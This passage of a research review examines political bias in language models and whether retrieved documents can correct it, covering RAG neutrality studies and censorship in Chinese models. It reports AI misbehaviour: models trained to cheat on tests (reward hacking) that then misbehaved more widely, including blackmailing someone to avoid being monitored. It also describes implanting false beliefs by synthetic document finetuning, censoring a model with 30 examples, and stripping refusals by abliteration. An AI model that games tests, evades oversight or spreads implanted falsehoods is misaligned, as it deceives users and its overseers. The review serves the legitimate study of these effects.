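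The instruction may also explain why the largest Llama needed almost no tilt. Its sensitivity, estimated from its two points, was about 1, so its answers moved one for one with the slant of the documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions about context more closely. Gemma 2 27B barely responded to retrieval, but it had no lean to correct. Qwen 2 7B had a strong liberal lean and a low sensitivity, and none of the embedders could balance its answers.

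Tilting the embedder took little compute, since it has 109 million parameters, far fewer than any of the models whose bias it offset. Its score on a standard retrieval benchmark fell only from 0.526 to 0.481 at worst. Picking at random from the top eight documents didn't help, since most of those were liberal too. The tilt that worked best on a half-liberal, half-conservative collection still worked when the researchers shifted the mix slightly.

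However, every answer in this test picks a side, so the system reaches an average of 0 by giving the liberal answer to half the questions and the conservative answer to the other half. Someone who asks only about the minimum wage still gets one side, and which side depends on the document the embedder fetched. The bias scores for documents are also rough. GPT-4o mini, which judged the documents, agreed with human annotators on 60% of a sample, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 64%.

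### Three articles, one from each side

A system that retrieves several articles could instead put both sides into one answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) used PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about American political news, to test how well models do this. Each question comes with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same event, as rated by the media-monitoring site AllSides. Each article alone contains enough to answer the question, so differences between answers come from which facts a model picks.

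To identify those facts, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer every question from each article separately, then split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. More than one side reported about 47,000 of them. Among the facts that only one side reported, an automatic detector labelled about 19,200 neutral and 5,200 slanted. A fact counted as slanted if including or stressing it could sway a reader's view. For example, one question was how Dan Bishop's ties to Donald Trump helped him win a special election in North Carolina, which was held after illegal ballot harvesting had voided the first result. An answer could emphasize either Trump's rally or the fraud and still be accurate.

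Three measures describe the answer that a model gives after reading all three articles:

Coverage = neutral facts in the answer ÷ all neutral facts on the list

BiasRatio = slanted facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

SBias for one side = that side's slanted facts in the answer ÷ all slanted facts from that side

Suppose the list for a question has 30 neutral facts, two slanted facts from the left and one from the right. An answer includes 14 of the neutral facts and one slanted fact from each side, for a total of 16. Its Coverage is 47% and its BiasRatio is 12.5%. Its SBias is 50% for the left and 100% for the right, even though it includes one slanted fact from each. The real lists also have few slanted facts, fewer than three per question across all three articles, so SBias is a noisy measure.

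Models still repeated slanted facts when the context included all three sides. GPT-4o mini had the highest Coverage (58.7%) and the highest BiasRatio. Llama 2 7B had the lowest BiasRatio (7.6%), but its Coverage was 11 points lower than GPT-4o mini's, and it repeated 55% to 60% of each side's slanted facts. In the models that Lai and colleagues tested on both the full set and a smaller sample, slanted facts were at least as likely as neutral ones to appear in the answer.

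The evidence that models favoured one side's slant is much weaker. The four models other than GPT-4o mini, which had written the reference answers, all repeated slanted facts from the right more often than those from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval for every gap includes zero, and on a sample of 500 questions the direction didn't hold for every model. SBias also varied by up to 7 points between runs of the same model. These intervals don't support the paper's claim that models consistently amplify the right's slant more than the centre's.

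Lai and colleagues then tried to reduce the slant with a short instruction to be neutral. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the less slanted of two answers.

| Model and method | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, right | SBias, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| With neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
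| After DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| With neutrality instruction | 42.8% | 6.7% | 62.0% | 57.2% | 55.5% |
| After DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% | 63.5% | 65.5% | 69.2% |

The neutrality instruction cut Qwen2's BiasRatio by a third, but the answers also lost a fifth of their neutral content and kept most of the slanted facts. A longer prompt that explained left, centre and right reporting had about the same effect. Lai and colleagues conclude that these methods lower bias mostly by reducing the amount of content in the models' answers.

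That explanation doesn't fully fit the table. BiasRatio is a proportion, so a shorter answer lowers it only if slanted facts disappear faster than the rest, and SBias shows that they mostly stayed. After DPO, the models repeated slightly more of the slanted facts and at most half as many neutral ones, which should have raised the ratio. Perhaps the answers contained many statements that matched nothing on the lists, or the averages weighted some questions more than others. Either way, a falling BiasRatio alone is poor evidence that an instruction removed a slant.

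Larger models didn't do better. In Qwen2.5, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised SBias by 7.9 points for the left, 5.8 for the right and 12.5 for the centre, while Coverage hardly changed. In Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion raised SBias by 5.1, 8.2 and 3.1 points for the same three groups. Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so most of these rises mean little on their own, but SBias rose in all six comparisons.

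None of this shows that the selection comes from political bias in the weights. The models may pick slanted facts because they are more vivid or appear closer to the top of a news story. The paper describes the articles as joined in the order left, centre, right, and if that order never varied, position could also favour one side. To trace the selection to the weights, one would ask each model the same questions without articles and check whether the facts it gives predict the ones it picks from the articles. The labels are also debatable, because the detector marks a fact as slanted when it estimates that about 30% of a panel would call it slanted, and its agreement with human labels is moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.45).

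### Opposing a stance that was measured first

PoliFrameQA gives models balanced evidence without first measuring which side they favor. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measures this first, on 107 disputed issues from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Some are political, such as gun control, and others are not, such as whether golf is a sport. Triedman and Shmatikov asked each model to choose a side with no arguments in the context, using six neutral wordings 15 times each. They then repeated the questions with human-written arguments in the context, which were all for one side, three for one side and one for the other, or equal in number for both. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

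When given no arguments, the models often had firm defaults. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. All five models also favored the "pro" side on most issues (79% for Llama 3.1 8B), so some of these defaults may reflect a tendency to affirm whatever is proposed.

One-sided arguments could shift a model's position almost completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B gave an unfavourable verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, in every trial where it saw only arguments against the law. Adding a single favourable argument reduced that to 6.7% of trials.

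If a model already leaned towards the law, a single supporting argument among four might give it grounds to return to that default, though it wouldn't change an ideal reader's verdict. Xie and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 tended to keep its own answer to factual questions once the context contained any support for it. A correction that relies on one-sided documents may therefore be fragile, because live retrieval will usually find some support for the other side too.

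Triedman and Shmatikov combine the shifts into a score for "open-mindedness". For each set of arguments that changes the model's majority answer, they take the change in the share of "pro" answers and multiply it by a weight:

score = 100 × Σ (weight × change in share) ÷ 9

The weight is 3 when the arguments are balanced, 2 when they are split three to one, and 1 when they are all on one side. If a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% when three of four arguments are "con", that set contributes 2 × 0.53 = 1.06, or about 12 points out of 100.

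Across all the issues, the five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1, which looks low given the paper's conclusion that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. Arguments that agree with a model's default can't flip it and so add nothing to its score, but the scores still suggest that dramatic reversals like the one on the Affordable Care Act were not typical. Some arguments even backfired. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban.

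Documents had their clearest effect on refusals. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials and on cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement in 68.9%. The refusals stopped when arguments were added, even balanced ones. This was probably because a request to choose between supplied arguments no longer resembled the requests for a personal opinion that the model had learned to decline, since arguments about guns and immigration can't have persuaded it that refusing was wrong. If so, an uneven pattern of refusals could return when a user asks without documents.

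When a model changes sides in this way, the facts it cites can stay nearly the same. In one example from Alali and colleagues, GPT-5 reversed its answer mostly by changing its emphasis. Asked whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, it first answered yes and mentioned unemployment, corruption and rising prices as contributing grievances. After a brief counterargument, it answered no, named corruption, unemployment and police brutality among the causes, and described democracy as the preferred way to address them.

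*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) tested opposing arguments after a model had already answered. Four small models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, with answers scored from −2 to 2, and then received a reply containing an argument written by GPT-4. Arguments against a statement moved answers by 0.96 to 1.44 points on average when they came as a reply, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 when they were part of the original question. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite for film directors, where an earlier answer usually made models' answers harder to change. On a question of opinion, a model may treat the reply as a sign of what the user wants to hear.

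Kaur's averages count movement in either direction, so some of the movement is noise. Llama 3.2 became more favourable to the statements, on average, when arguments against them appeared in the question. The models stuck to their answers on whether one's own race is superior and whether anyone can be naturally homosexual, but often switched on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. Safety training probably protects answers on topics like race and homosexuality. If so, documents can most easily change the views that developers didn't deliberately train the models to hold.

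### Repetition and order

Real searches return several documents that partly repeat each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies such groups using GroupQA, a new dataset that pairs 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 passages from the web. The passages are split almost evenly between the two sides. A few questions touch on policy, such as whether the diamond industry benefits mining regions, but many are closer to science, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory.

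With the full mix of passages, the four main models changed their original answer on only 10.4% to 21.5% of questions. When every passage opposed the original answer, they changed it on 63% to 68% of questions, so about a third of the answers stayed the same even then.

Replacing the different passages with paraphrases of a single one raised the rate to between 70% and 77%. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 70B, different passages worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as more were added. This may be partly because the average question has fewer than five passages on each side, so the different passages can run out, while a model can write as many paraphrases as the experimenter wants.

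When the context already contained a passage for each side, repetition had less effect and models needed more evidence to change their answers. Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different passages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models didn't. Developers can therefore remove near-duplicates from search results and include at least one dissenting document. That document reduces the influence of repeated claims, but for the same reason it makes a biased default answer harder to change.

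The order of the passages had a small effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting that answer came first than when it came last. Xie and colleagues had found a far larger effect in the other direction with Llama 2 7B, which kept its answer more often when the supporting passage came last. There is evidently no general rule about where to put a correction, and researchers who don't vary the order may mistake a model's sensitivity to passage order for a political preference.

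Naphade also reports that documents change larger models' answers less. A curve fitted to ten open models implies that documents shift the probability of "yes" by 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 12 at 70 billion, though individual models fall well off the curve. The paper's claim that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is about ten times as changeable as Llama 3.1 70B is doubtful, because the two figures behind it nearly match the change in each model's average probability after reading the documents. Shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out in such averages.

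The effect of model size is unsettled. Kim and colleagues found that, among Llama models, the largest one's answers followed the documents most closely. This is compatible with GroupQA's curve because the tasks differ. Their system supplied one passage that usually took a side, whereas GroupQA's curve comes from contexts in which the passages disagree.

Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced it most, then removed the documents one at a time to see which actually had. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions, so a user can't rely on it to identify which source produced a slanted answer.

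### Adopting a slant and reporting one

If retrieved documents can correct a model's bias, a slanted collection should also be able to introduce one. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted science. The researchers used a statistical analysis of which words tend to occur together to sort the articles along several dimensions. Texts that endorsed hydroxychloroquine were at one end of the main dimension, and texts on the pandemic's psychological effects were at the other.

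Four models answered 36 questions with and without passages from the matching texts. Salari and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to those texts, with 1 as the maximum score. When the passages endorsed hydroxychloroquine, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87, and in vocabulary from 0.66 to 0.72. They conclude that the answers took on the ideology of the retrieved texts.

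The direction of the effect is believable, but similarity is a poor measure of ideology. An answer that hydroxychloroquine saves lives and an answer that it doesn't would share most of their vocabulary and much of their subject, so both could score as similar to the same article. Similarity of meaning rose most, from 0.73 to 0.83, for the texts on mental health, which aren't on either side of the dispute over treatments. The models were also prompted to use only the retrieved passages, so a close resemblance mainly shows that they followed that instruction.

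The study's most vivid example used no retrieved documents. Given an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that trials had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. When the prompt described the ideology and asked for an answer that reflected it, Gemini wrote that the combination had "shown promise". The model evidently had the correct information and contradicted it on request. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), a related experiment, found that how closely answers align with retrieved ideological texts also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The effect varied with the prompt and system design.

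A model that repeats a slanted document may be reporting what the document claims or asserting it as true. These are easier to tell apart when the question is explicitly about someone else's position. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The context included a passage on the party's position, adapted from official voting guides. Other models graded whether each answer was faithful to the passage, free of added judgement and expressed with appropriate certainty.

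In one version, the researchers replaced a party's position with that of the opposing party furthest from it ideologically, but kept the first party's name. The average score in the German test stayed within a point of the 97% the models scored with genuine passages, so they mostly attributed to the party a position it rejects, because the document did. The prompt had not restricted them to the document, so this is better evidence that context can override what a model has learned than the studies that instruct the model to follow its sources. But the models were describing a party's platform, so the result doesn't show that a document would change a model's own lean on the same issue.

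What the models had learned about the parties mattered more when the evidence was poor. Scores fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when a second passage contradicted it. With no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory. When they did, 93% of Claude's answers and 79% of Qwen's were correct. When two passages conflicted in the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first, which tended to be the party's real one. Either the order of the passages or the models' memory could explain that choice, and the pattern didn't recur in the Dutch test.

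Models also softened the parties' language, even when they reported the position correctly. In the German test they did this more often with the swapped passages than with the genuine ones. GPT-5.4 did it most, and all three models treated parties unevenly, particularly the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. This measurement is less reliable than the others because the graders disagreed more about softening, and because Peters and colleagues had made some passages more forceful when standardising them. Still, replacing the party names with labels such as "Party A", while leaving the passages otherwise unchanged, improved the result most for the AfD. The models' tone therefore depended partly on which party was named, even though they took its position from the document.

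## Models whose beliefs or censorship are known to have been trained in

When a document fails to change a model's political answer, the cause is often unclear. The model may have a political bias in its weights, or it may be responding to the order of the passages or the wording of the question. The cause is easier to identify in two groups of models. Researchers have trained some models to act on a specific false claim, so they know what they added to the weights and how the model answered before. Other models come from Chinese developers, who work under published rules that limit what their models may say about politics, so researchers can infer from the rules which way the bias should run.

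### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote many of each kind, and revised them. The researchers then trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated answers.

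The researchers also tried to produce the same beliefs with context alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each false fact, making them as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The prompted model has the truth in its weights and the falsehood in its context, which is the reverse of a political correction.

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, or whether a false claim affects answers that depend on it even when the question doesn't mention it. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The prompted model and the SDF model both used the false claims in most of these tasks, except when the claims were the least plausible ones. Context can therefore change answers to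 related questions as well as answers about the claim itself, at least when someone has optimised the prompt for that purpose.

The two methods differed on the second measure, robustness to challenge. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the SDF model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it.

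The SDF result is a clear case of context failing to override weights, because the arguments in the context supported the truth. The prompted model's reversal is harder to interpret. The model may have abandoned the claim because it appeared only in the prompt, or because it was false and the arguments against it were better. A true correction in the prompt would be supported by the better arguments, so it might survive a challenge more often than these false claims did.

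In another test, the SDF model read a full account of the true world and one of the false world, then chose which was more likely to be real. This resembles giving a biased model a good article from each side. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering did little to reduce how often it chose the false account. On simpler questions, it changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions.

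SDF worked better when the claim was more plausible to begin with. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Claims about recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, were much more stable. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. State narratives about a protest or a disputed election probably resemble the claims about recent events in this respect, because few other facts in the training data contradict them, whereas much of physics contradicts an inverse cube law.

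Labelling the documents as false didn't prevent this. When the researchers began every training document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, only the most absurd claims became harder to implant. The model could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A developer who leaves propaganda in the training data with a warning attached may therefore get much the same model as without the warning.

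For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed the most plausible SDF claims, including all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

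The paper states that prompted models' internal representations show that the model "knows" the claims are false. The results don't support a claim that strong, because the ordinary probes showed the opposite, and Slocum and colleagues themselves warn that a probe can detect traces of how a claim got into the model without detecting disbelief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that an SDF model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. There is some evidence against role-play. SDF models mostly kept the claim when told to scrutinise their reasoning, whereas a model that had only been told to pretend the claim was true did badly.

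### An implanted belief about what is acceptable

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, implanted a judgement, which is closer to a political value than a belief about cake temperatures is. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. The training set of about 56,000 documents presented the practice as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and kept doing so under hostile prompts and in debate, which made the belief deep by the tests of Slocum and colleagues.

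Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat. Earlier research had found that models trained in this way often start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored. It had also found that a short system prompt during training, stating that cheating is acceptable in this case, largely prevents the wider misbehaviour. The prompt worked here too, but the implanted belief did not, although its content was almost the same. Models with the implanted belief scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without either the belief or the prompt.

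Their explanation is that SDF adds new associations more easily than it breaks old ones. In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did make the cheating models adopt those stances. If that is right, a model can answer questions as though its belief has changed while an older association still affects how it learns. The study measured the effects of later training, so it doesn't show that a prompt would override an implanted value in conversation. It does show that passing tests of generality and robustness is weaker evidence of a changed belief than it seems, whether a developer is trying to add a political outlook or remove one.

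### Whether a model adopts a fact from its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, designed a score that separates adopting a claim from only reporting it. They put a false fact inside a labelled tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked questions that depended on it. Their score is

belief rate = answers that act on the fact and never name the prompt as its source ÷ all answers

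An answer counts as a failure if it begins "the provided facts state that", even if it then uses the fact, or if the tag appears in its reasoning trace. On simple questions, the ordinary model's belief rate was 9%.

Qwen followed the false fact more often than this figure might suggest, but when it did, it almost always said where the fact came from. Such answers are a partial success for someone correcting a biased model, because the user gets the document's claim and can see its source. But the model has reported the claim without adopting it, which could matter when the user later asks a question for which the document isn't an obvious source.

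Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations, using a Jacobian lens. This is a way of translating the numbers in a middle layer into words. The simpler method that Fouilhé and colleagues used leaves out what the later layers would do to those numbers. The Jacobian lens approximates that missing transformation with a matrix, fitted separately for each layer:

word scores at layer *l* = output step (J*ₗ* × h*ₗ*)

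Here h*ₗ* is the list of activations at layer *l*, J*ₗ* is the matrix that maps them to the end of the network, and the output step is the model's normal step for scoring possible next words. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and Chinese equivalents, appeared in the scores.

These words appeared much more strongly in the ordinary model when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no tag, so the model still registered the fact as false. The ordinary model rarely writes text that simply asserts the false fact, so for this comparison the researchers had it read answers written by a specially trained version. The results might have been different for text the ordinary model wrote itself, but this is a smaller worry because the researchers got similar results when they took the measurement from the prompt alone.

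Sutradhar and Roger made the specially trained version with a variant of SDF. They trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false facts and put each document's fact in the tag before it. On facts absent from training, the belief rate rose to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Through the lens, a false fact in the tag now looked much like a true one. But when challenged repeatedly, the model abandoned the claim more often than a model trained by SDF on that one fact.

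A developer could use the same method to make a model adopt corrections from its context, but the model would adopt propaganda just as readily. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model invented an authority for the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. Training the model further not to mention the prompt raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger trust that result less because this training directly rewarded a better score.

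Their lens reading seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose probes mostly classified prompted falsehoods as true. But the two studies used models of very different sizes, and Slocum and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 20 prompts, whereas a bare fact in a tag gives a model little reason to accept it. The lens can also pick up a trace of doubt in a statement that a probe, which sorts statements into two classes, would still class as true.

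None of these facts is ideological, and in both studies the falsehood was in the context. The lens experiment hints at what happens when the falsehood is in the weights instead. A model trained by SDF on one false fact registered other false facts as false, but not the one it was trained on. The lens reading therefore follows what training put into the weights, true or not. A model trained on a state narrative might register an accurate document as false while repeating its contents correctly.

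### Official positions in Chinese models

In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers implanted an ideological claim in a model by training it further on text scripted by the Chinese state. The model had answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 examples it described China as democratic and invoked the Communist Party's idea of "people's democracy". Ordinary models may have absorbed some of the same material. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet the same political questions in Chinese and English, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time.

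A model can learn a scripted answer from far fewer examples. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, with little change in its scores on mathematics and science. It also began to censor Chinese political topics that the 30 examples didn't cover.

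The censored answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Naseh and colleagues ran it outside DeepSeek's website, so a filter on the site can't explain their results. They collected questions on 96 sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped those that any of three OpenAI and Meta models flagged as unsafe, and kept the ones that R1 censored. R1 responded to 97.3% of the remaining 10,030 prompts with a standard statement of the official position and refused the other 2.7%. In both cases it skipped its usual reasoning trace. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come.

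DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave an official-style answer to 12.92% of the same prompts and refused 0.48%. The comparison favors V3, because Naseh and colleagues had chosen prompts that R1 censored, and any other model would probably censor fewer of them. But R1 also censored a very high share of 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 subjects. It censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs censored at most 0.3% of the original prompts, so a model can evidently learn R1's way of reasoning without its political answers.

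Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no more likely than the non-Chinese models to give such answers.

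The inaccurate answers varied. One model disputed the question, replying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the online environment clean, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A third stated that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

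Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference. Their best evidence that it did is that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general difference in quality or caution wouldn't explain. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect, also refused least often. But it was developed at a university, which could explain its low refusal rate equally well.

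### Official framing of other countries

The effect also appears in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reports a test in which four Chinese models answered 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China, for 5,760 answers in all. The questions ranged from food to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far material about China, often official slogans, had displaced material about the country in question. When asked about Australia's view of the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence on Australia, then turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party.

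Most answers were unaffected, and 551 scored 2 or 3. On the ten most affected topics, 24% of answers had those scores when the questions were in English, and 59% did when the same questions were in Mandarin.

| Share of answers with substantial Chinese state framing, ten most affected topics | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
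| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 would have seemed nearly free of the official framing if it had been tested only in English. The weights may be the same in both columns, so the language of the question, which is part of the context, seems to determine whether the framing appears. CEIAS sent each question only once, through a service that routes requests to different providers. Some providers may add their own system prompts, so part of the framing could come from hidden context.

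CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers the official framing, whichever country is involved, but China wasn't among the countries it tested. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) did include China, and found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about political activity there than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. This matches political scientists' finding that Chinese censors worry more about people gathering than about criticism.

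### From refusal to reframing

Studies that count only refusals miss a growing share of the censorship. The Chinese rules allow a model to either refuse a sensitive question or answer it within official limits, according to CEIAS, and a fluent answer is less likely to annoy users. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured refusals and state-aligned answers separately in nine models that can read images. Their main test used 200 political photographs. For instance, a model that described the man standing before a column of tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade would count as giving a state-aligned answer.

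Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose. The newest model was also larger and had a different design, so the trend may not come from a deliberate policy change. Chinese-language prompts roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing in the nine models, two of which came from outside China. If a model used such framing in 10% of its English answers, tripling the odds would raise the share to 25% in Chinese.

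Pan and Xu found that language mattered much less than where a model came from, while CEIAS found a large effect of language. Pan and Xu compared refusals across languages and CEIAS measured framing, which helps to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found that when Chinese models don't comply with a request, they deflect more and refuse less if the request is in Chinese, so counting refusals would miss much of what changes when a user switches language.

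A model can keep its political slant after its refusals are removed. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested a Qwen model after abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes the direction in the activations associated with refusing. The original model refused 23 of 27 questions about 1989, and the edited one refused none. But the edited model still called Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China, or used the Chinese equivalent, in 115 of 243 answers, down from 166. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, and that most of the suppression was in the omissions and wording of its answers.

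In practice, reframing is harder to correct with context than refusal is. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can find a document to paste in, but users who get a smooth account of vocational training centres in Xinjiang have no particular reason to look for one.

### Missing and suppressed knowledge

A model may fail to state a fact because it never learned it, or because training taught it not to state it. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed information about many protests from the Chinese internet, and a model trained on what remains would have gaps even if its developer did nothing further. The answer about Liu Xiaobo could come from such a gap, since models often invent details about people they have little information on. R1's answers on Taiwan look more like suppression, because a model has to recognise the sensitive questions to give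 a prepared statement on exactly those.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues found strong evidence of suppressed knowledge in Qwen (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). They prepared 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it produced 73%. That training couldn't have taught it the additional facts, so they must already have been in the weights.

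Changing only the context also made the models answer more truthfully. The researchers put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. The same method worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Much of the gain seems to come from having a conversation already in the context, because ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also helped. No method removed all the false answers.

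The models also don't seem to treat the official account as true. When asked to judge one of their own censored answers as if another model had written it, they identified falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI. The researchers also trained simple probes on unrelated statements, pairing each statement once with an instruction to be accurate and once with an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes could separate Qwen's truthful answers from its censored ones. This agrees with the crosscoder result, in which suppressing a feature for the party's positions made Qwen answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square. In the SDF models, by contrast, probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true, but those probes were trained on true and false statements, so the comparison is loose.

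These results don't show how much of the censorship in Chinese models is suppression. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly, so it was guaranteed to have some of the knowledge. It is impossible to tell whether the 27% of facts that never appeared in its answers were missing from the model or still suppressed.

The distinction matters because a document supplies information. When a model lacks that information, the document fills the gap, and the experiments on obscure facts suggest that a model with only a weak answer of its own will usually follow the document. When the model already has the information, the document mostly repeats what is in the weights. The obstacle is then a trained response to a certain kind of question, which extra facts don't directly change. A document could still help by changing the kind of request the model is dealing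 with, but then almost any document might work, and the effect could end when the user asks a plain question again.

### Giving a censored model the document

Naseh and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, translated them into English, and asked R1 to summarise them or translate them into another language. They did the same with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship in either task, although R1 censored its answers to nearly every direct question on most of the same subjects.

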